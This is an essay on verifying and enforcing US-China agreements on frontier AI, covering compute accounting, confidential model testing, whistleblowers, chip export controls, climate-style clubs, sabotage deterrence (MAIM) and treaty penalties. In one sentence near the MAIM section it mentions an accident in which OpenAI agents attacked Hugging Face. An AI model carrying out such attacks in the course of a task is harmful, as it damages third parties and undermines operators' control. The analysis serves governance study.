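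Network taps are devices that record the data passing between chips or between a cluster and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all the traffic on the link between a data centre and the internet. This would let inspectors check a developer's account against the recorded traffic, but it does not address hidden data centres.

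Features built into the chips could give the most precise evidence, since a chip could sign a record of each model it trained and the data it used. But inspectors would depend on the security of the chips they were inspecting. Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 weaknesses in the relevant security features of Intel and AMD processors in 2024. Hardware flaws often cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

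For this reason Harack and colleagues put more hope in separate devices, which they think might take as little as several months of focused effort to design, build and install. Baker and colleagues agree that such devices suit existing chips better, but list unsolved problems in making, securing and interpreting them. Their caution seems better founded, because each side would have to be sure that the other had not hidden a way to spy or sabotage in any device.

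Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but that states could do so after five years of serious effort. They thought joint projects that pool resources could already be verified, but expected only limited success with AI weapons even after five years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that treaty proposals still depend on mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade", such as meters on chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, late November 2026), a joint study by American, Chinese and British researchers, also concludes that practical arrangements need more research and testing. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare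 verification measures.

### Proving compliance without handing over the model

The evidence that would reassure a rival may also help it. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. It is more severe for some kinds of evidence than for others. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and the location of a data centre is probably no more sensitive. Model weights are far more sensitive because a rival that copied them could use the model.

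Harack and colleagues propose that inspectors test the model without ever seeing it:

1. The developer's data centre turns the model, code and data into a cryptographic commitment, a short string that does not reveal the originals but would no longer match if anyone changed them.
2. The other state receives the string.
3. The developer sends the originals, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together.
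4. The neutral centre confirms that the originals match the string and runs the agreed checks, including tests that the inspecting state has kept secret.
5. Only the results leave the building.

Parts of the checking process already work. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, using security features in existing chips. The idea also has support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's security centre, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Dong also wants tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did.

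The neutral data centre is the political weak point. Each government would have to send its developers' most valuable files to a building that the other also guards, and trust that the other's secret tests were not designed to steal them. Limiting how much information can leave the building would help, since a "pass" or "fail" reveals very little. But if a test gave an unclear result, human experts might need to look more closely, and each inspection would expose more information.

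The tools could also do harm if misused. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could centralise information and power, and they would exempt smaller users of compute from it. Monitoring every computer would protect against more breaches, but few people would want to live under it.

### People who know

Whistleblowers can report violations without any new technology. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowing, staff interviews and national intelligence as three of their six "layers" of verification, alongside chip features, network taps and sensors. Each layer is supposed to be able to verify compliance on its own, so that the others still work if one fails. Harack and colleagues trust human sources less and would not let an agreement depend on them alone.

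A secret training run is much more likely to be exposed if many people know about it. If 200 people knew and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would do so. With 20 people, the chance would be only 18%. Their decisions would not be independent, however, because a government can choose staff it trusts and frighten the others. The Soviet germ weapons programme, for example, stayed largely hidden for years despite its huge staff. Whistleblowers are therefore a useful addition in open societies but a much less certain one in closed societies, so a US-Chinese agreement would leave China better informed about American compliance than the United States would be about Chinese compliance.

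Staff can also reveal secrets unrelated to the treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest confidential reporting channels that cover only breaches of the agreed rules.

### Can anyone verify software?

Sceptics say an arms control treaty for AI is hopeless because AI is software, which people can copy, hide and send anywhere. Cyberweapons are evidence for this view. Harack and colleagues accept that robust agreements about cyberweapons are infeasible because states can develop and store them in secret.

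Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and chips can't be sent over the internet as software can. This makes compliance feasible to check during training but much harder to check afterwards, because a dangerous model can run on far fewer chips than it took to train. Baker and colleagues say their scheme does not necessarily cover small-scale use of a frontier model.

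Harack and colleagues also argue that cryptography already verifies digital activity worldwide, since the internet depends on it. That is true, but the cryptography behind a secure website can prove only that a message came from the right sender and that nobody altered it, not that the sender has no other computer.

Developers can also make progress by running models they already have. They can give a model more time on each problem or set many copies to work on AI research. Checks on training alone would miss this, but full compute accounting would cover it, because developers would have to declare all large-scale use of their chips, including running finished models. Inspectors could then re-run samples of a model's answers much as they re-run training. But the records they would need would contain users' private conversations, and re-runs do not always produce identical text, even when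 the developer has reported honestly.

A treaty could instead restrict the research that makes models more efficient, as Scher and colleagues propose. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how inspectors might check such restrictions and acknowledges that others could misuse the same mechanisms. Large experiments need many chips, so they would show up in the accounts, but inspectors would have to watch researchers to find ideas worked out on a whiteboard.

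Baker and colleagues do not expect verification to hold back a given capability indefinitely, because chips become more numerous and algorithms more efficient. They think it could let governments understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. On that view, a treaty whose limits became unenforceable after five years would still have been worth signing if governments had used that time to prepare.

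### How much certainty is enough?

No method gives certainty, but Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as a level that a state might accept. Harack and colleagues treat the level as a political choice, since more confidence requires more money, more time or giving up some secrecy. The level needed also depends on how dangerous the race seems. In the race game described earlier, when the risk of disaster was 20%, a developer needed to be about 50% sure that its rival would be careful, and when the risk was 12%, it needed to be 83% sure.

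Suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival is complying. Inspectors would catch a cheating state 70% of the time and never accuse an innocent one. If they find nothing, the government should raise its estimate to 83% (0.6 ÷ [0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3]), which only just meets the stricter requirement. Fairly weak inspections can therefore support an agreement when both sides fear the technology, but not when they think it is mostly safe. Speed also matters, because late detection gives a cheating state more time to benefit.

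A government that trusts inspections too much can choose badly as a result. If inspectors would actually catch a cheat only 20% of the time, their clean report should raise the government's estimate that the other side is complying only to 65%. At a 12% risk of disaster, a government that holds back because of that report can expect a payoff of about 12, whereas rushing would bring it about 23. Everyone else is worse off too, because they believe nobody is racing when somebody may be. This is a reason to pay experts to try to defeat verification methods before any treaty depends on them, as Baker and colleagues recommend.

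Accurate findings of compliance can also mislead the public about safety. Baker and colleagues stress that a model may stay below an agreed limit on training compute or test scores and still be dangerous. If governments announced that every developer had complied, many people would take that to mean every model was safe.

False alarms can also undermine an agreement. If a search of 10,000 small data centres wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have to investigate 100 innocent sites, perhaps to find one that was breaking the rules. Baker and colleagues would first request an explanation, then carry out a focused investigation, and demand more intrusive access only if doubts remained.

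## What could be done about those who break the rules or stay outside?

Inspectors can show that somebody has broken an agreement but cannot make the offender stop. The possible responses depend on whether the offender is a member state, a private developer or a state that never signed.

When a member state cheats on a treaty, the others may be allowed to stop complying with it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which codifies the rules for treaties, lets one party to a two-state treaty suspend or end it after a serious breach by the other. In a larger treaty, if one member's breach radically changes everyone's position, as cheating on disarmament can, any other member may suspend its duties.

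If a developer disobeys its own government, that government is responsible for acting first. It can fine the company, prosecute its managers or cut the power to its data centre. Other states may find it hard to tell whether the government has lost control of the company or is deliberately allowing the work, so an agreement could set a deadline for stopping it. If the work continued past the deadline, the other members would treat the state itself as having broken the agreement.

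A treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it, so a state that never joined has not violated it. Members can therefore only withhold things they did not owe that state, such as technology or security help.

### Ending restraint in return

The simplest response to someone who cheats is to stop holding back too. In the two-player race game, threatening to do this is believable when the risk of disaster is 5%, because a player whose rival rushes does better by rushing too.

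If each reckless player instead adds its own 20% risk, the victim gets −100 if it stays careful and −130 if it rushes. The victim does better to leave the breach unpunished, and its rival knows this. Reciprocal withdrawal can therefore deter least where the technology is most dangerous. It also endangers states that complied. If one of ten members cheats and the other nine resume development, each of the nine puts at risk eight others that had kept their word.

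A victim can make its threat to withdraw more believable by threatening to withdraw only partly. It could stop sharing test results, or raise its own training limit but keep it well below the dangerous level. But these steps would hardly worry a state that was about to win the race.

### How a club makes staying out expensive

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) worked out how countries could deter free-riding on emission cuts without giving up their own cuts. Club members agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide, which each applies at home through a tax or tradable permits. They also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon was emitted in making them. A country joins if the tariff would cost it more than the carbon price.

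Nordhaus simulated climate clubs among 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs on non-members from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no stable club made more than minimal emissions cuts. At $25 a tonne, nearly every region joined when the tariff was a few per cent. At $100, much of the world stayed out even with a 10% tariff. Small penalties can therefore support moderate obligations but not very demanding ones.

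The tariff is a believable punishment because a small tariff benefits the country that imposes it by lowering the price it pays for imports. The country would lose that benefit if outsiders retaliated, so Nordhaus wanted international law changed to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation.

The earlier example of a treaty among 20 states shows how penalties can make a club grow. Each contribution costs 10 and gives every state 3, so a state loses 7 by joining, and only four do. Suppose each member also imposes a penalty of 1 on every outsider, at no cost to itself. With four members, an outsider faces a total penalty of 4, which is less than the 7 it would lose by joining, so it stays out. With eight members, the penalty is 8, so it joins. Each new member raises the penalty for the remaining outsiders, until all 20 states are members and the total gain is 1,000 instead of 200. Clubs need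 a large core of founders because the penalties are too weak to take membership from four to eight. The Montreal Protocol secured such a core through its minimum-participation clause.

For frontier AI, the penalty would have to be much larger. At a 5% risk, a player in the race game gains 25 by rushing against a careful rival, so the club would have to withhold benefits worth more than a quarter of the prize. A government that expects superintelligence to decide the balance of power will not give up superintelligence to avoid a 3% tariff. But modest benefits might be enough for a country far behind in the race.

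### What could an AI club withhold?

| Benefit | Who could withhold it | Effect on work already under way | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The United States and the few countries that make chips or chip-making machines | None, since delivered chips keep working | Smuggling and home-made substitutes |
| Cloud computing | States that host data centres or supply their chips | Immediate | Reaches only those who rent abroad |
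| Frontier models | Developers and their governments | Immediate for hosted models, none for downloaded ones | Rivals give models away |
| Security help | Governments and developers | Little | An outsider's weakness can endanger members |
| Markets for AI products | Large importers such as the EU | Lost revenue over months | Military programmes do not need customers |

A club should not withhold safety methods or urgent warnings from outsiders, because an accident outside the club would hurt its members too. It could reserve help with protecting ordinary computer networks for members, but criminals who broke into an outsider's systems might use those systems to attack members.

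O'Keefe (2024) builds a club from these materials in *Chips for Peace*. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. The United States and its allies would make three commitments:

1. They regulate frontier AI at home to reduce its dangers.
2. They share the benefits of safe AI widely, including with countries that do not build frontier models.
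3. They prevent non-members from undercutting the first two commitments, above all by controlling exports of chips and of the machines that make them.

A country that imports all its advanced chips has nowhere else to buy comparable ones, so this is a stronger inducement than a tariff. It would give up a frontier programme it probably could not afford and get access to AI in return. China has far more to give up and is building its own chip industry. The founders would also have to keep the first commitment themselves, and in early December 2026 the United States still had no federal law limiting frontier development. Without such a law, the third commitment alone would look like an attempt to preserve an American lead.

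### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States already uses access to chips as leverage, though not to enforce a safety agreement. It had barred most sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could apparently still rent time on the same chips elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as demand in China fell.

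On 16 November the US Commerce Department released a rule to close that route. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), contains these measures:

- An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, including companies with a parent there.
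- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence unless they are for American companies.
- Data centres that already serve such customers on a large scale have 90 days to get a licence.
- Countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions or tighter chip controls of their own.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

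"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts this at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. It equals about 760 H100s, which score about 15,800 each. At the speed assumed in the earlier training example, 760 H100s would do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 38 data centres, each just under the limit. Because the rule counts linked centres together, it leaves room for ordinary business but not for frontier training.

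Restricting access to advanced chips gives the US some leverage over China. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. Shares in the Chinese developer MiniMax fell by up to 6.5% the day after the new curbs, but shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by up to 9% because investors expected China to buy more of its own chips. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips they could still buy under licence. He thought China's own chips were probably many years behind. Each new restriction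 gives China another reason to catch up, so restrictions may become less effective the more the US uses them.

A penalty also works as leverage only if the target knows how to end it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips. It names no safety measure that would earn relief, although officials will consider licence applications case by case. It also says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the American side of the AI dialogue with China, so his department could have offered licences in exchange for inspections. Neither government has announced such an offer.

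The United States has also both loosened and tightened its chip export policy. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had officials review certain chip sales to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. The new restrictions came ten months later. Rush Doshi, a former White House adviser on China quoted by VOA, attributed them to a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and an alleged Chinese spy. If he is right, Chinese restraint would not have prevented them.

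### How China responded

On 17 November, China's Ministry of Commerce said in *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026) that the United States had departed from the two presidents' consensus, and threatened countermeasures if it persisted. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which the United States held off new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals. American officials had complained that China was not delivering enough, so each side already had some reason to doubt the other.

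China did not retaliate at once. On 24 November it extended its suspension of controls on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). Zhao Minghao of Fudan University, quoted in Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, said Beijing was keeping the dispute separate from the trade truce but retained a "re-escalation switch".

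China has banned these mineral exports to the United States before, in December 2024, in response to earlier chip controls. A year later the two governments traded concessions. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) links an American suspension of controls on the affiliates of blacklisted companies to China's suspension of limits on rare earths. Governments can therefore use export controls to get other export controls lifted, but these controls have not yet led to any restraint in AI development.

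It is harder to judge whether the November rule damaged the safety talks. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had set the next dialogue for 27 November. In early December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* still described the status of the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. The channel was already late when the rule appeared, and Xi called for cooperation on AI risks three days afterward, so the rule does not fully explain the uncertainty. But it probably made Chinese officials less willing to believe that restraint would bring them better access to chips.

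The rule may also have weakened America's own club. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had just signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains, yet both now need licences for advanced chips, with some exceptions. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that Israeli chip designers, whose government also signed, cannot qualify for one of the easier routes to having their chips made abroad. Countries have no strong reason to join a club that treats members much like outsiders. The firm also notes that the rule removed a control on exporting model weights that the United States had never enforced. The government thus gave up one legal means of withholding frontier models, although developers can still refuse customers.

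A safety agreement could instead use the same controls to reward compliance. The United States could publish the limits and inspections required for each licence, and say that it would revoke the licence after a breach. Renting out computing power would suit this arrangement better than selling chips, because the supplier can cut off access, but the November rule restricts such rentals.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

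Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a threat that needs no treaty and also works against outsiders. If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy, and argue that the great powers are already in this position. The argument has four premises:

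1. A state that built superintelligence first could dominate its rivals, or lose control and endanger them, so they cannot afford to let it finish.
2. Rivals can detect the project, because it needs very large data centres and spies can get inside it.
3. They can disable it, since data centres and their power supplies are hard to defend.
4. States that know this will not start.

The attacks could begin with covert interference in a training run, go on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power supplies, and end with physical strikes.

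In the race game, the threat of sabotage deters a state only if sabotage would leave it worse off than if it had not rushed. At a 5% risk, a state that rushes alone expects 75 instead of 50. If sabotage only puts it back at 50, it has nothing to lose by trying. If sabotage leaves it with 25, because it has lost its investment and its rivals now race too, the threat deters it when the sabotage is more likely than not to succeed.

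The weakest premise is that a bid for dominance would be visible, because satellite images cannot show what a data centre computes or reveal a better algorithm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 large projects are real bids for dominance, and intelligence agencies flag 80% of those but also wrongly flag 10% of the rest. They would flag 40 real bids and 95 harmless projects, so if every flagged project were attacked, about seven in ten attacks would hit a harmless one.

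Hendrycks and colleagues would watch for AI systems that carry out AI research with little human help, rather than for superintelligence. This would give an earlier and more specific warning, but the threshold is unclear. At a Hong Kong forum reported by The Free Press Journal, panellists agreed that the industry was already dealing with AI that builds its own successors. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University cautioned there that a developer may not know in advance when its model will cross a limit. In that case, its rivals would find it even harder to tell.

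Escalation is a danger even if the intelligence is right. A state whose data centre is destroyed may retaliate against other kinds of targets. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments make the steps of escalation clear beforehand, prefer cyberattacks to physical ones, and build data centres away from cities so that an attack kills fewer people. These precautions would help, but a developer with good backups could recover from a cyberattack within weeks, and its rivals would then have to choose between giving up and bombing. Fear of sabotage also gives states a reason to hide or fortify their data centres, which may tempt a rival to strike before the work is finished.

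Private developers complicate the threat further, because it is aimed at governments that may not know what their companies are doing. Under MAIM, rivals would target a dangerous project whoever owned it, so the company also has a reason to hold back. But a company may count on its government for protection, and the harm of a war would fall on others. A foreign government might also mistake an accident like the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face for sabotage.

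MAIM could still support an agreement, since a state that fears sabotage has more reason to accept inspectors who can show that its project is harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues favour such inspections. However, the information inspectors need, such as the location of chips and power lines, could also help a rival attack the project, so states may refuse inspections.

### Penalties that arrive in time

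The table compares responses to a state that secretly starts a 100-day training run like the one in the earlier example.

| Response | How soon it could take effect | Would it stop the run? | Cost to those who respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency consultation | Hours or days | Only if the state agrees | Very little |
| Ending cloud access | Hours | Yes, if the run uses rented chips | Lost sales |
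| Ending chip deliveries | Days | No, but it limits later runs | Lost sales, possible retaliation |
| Tariffs | Months | No | Dearer imports, possible retaliation |
| Reciprocal withdrawal | Days to months, depending on notice | No | More danger for everyone |
| Sabotage | Days, if prepared | Perhaps | Risk of war |

Emergency consultations should come first because they can clear up a false alarm. Officials need to agree beforehand on what they will discuss. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, said at the Hong Kong forum that the United States and China should align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which ones each must report. Consultations also need a time limit, since a rule-breaker could prolong them until its model was ready.

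Automatic penalties would save more time. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions returned 30 days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could not protect Iran, so sanctions returned in September 2025 despite Russian and Chinese objections. A similar clause in an AI agreement could end licences for chips and cloud computing unless the parties voted to continue them. With the same 30-day period, the licences would end before a 100-day training run finished if inspectors detected the run within its first two months.

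Penalties can also rise with repeated offences. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, found that communities that had managed fisheries, forests or irrigation well for generations usually began with light penalties for a first offence. Light first penalties suit late reports and incomplete chip registers, where harsh ones would only discourage honesty. They do not suit a training run that could give a state a lasting lead, because there may be no second offence to punish more heavily. For AI, the penalty should depend on both how close a breach brings a state to a dangerous capability and how often the state has broken the rules.

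Exit clauses matter because a state can leave lawfully instead of cheating. Cautious governments may refuse to sign an agreement they can never leave, but a short notice period gives little protection. If the agreement requires 90 days' notice, a state that secretly starts a 100-day training run on the day it gives notice would finish 10 days after leaving, rather than the 100 days it would take if it waited until it had left. Inspections should therefore become stricter during the notice period.

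The notice period should also restart if a state suspends its withdrawal and later decides to leave after all. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. Ten years later, it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice.

None of the peaceful penalties in the table would stop a state that trained a model at home on its own chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that each side let the other install shutdown devices in its clusters. These might stop such a state, but the parties would have to accept them before anyone broke the rules, and inspectors would still have to find any cluster that lacked them.
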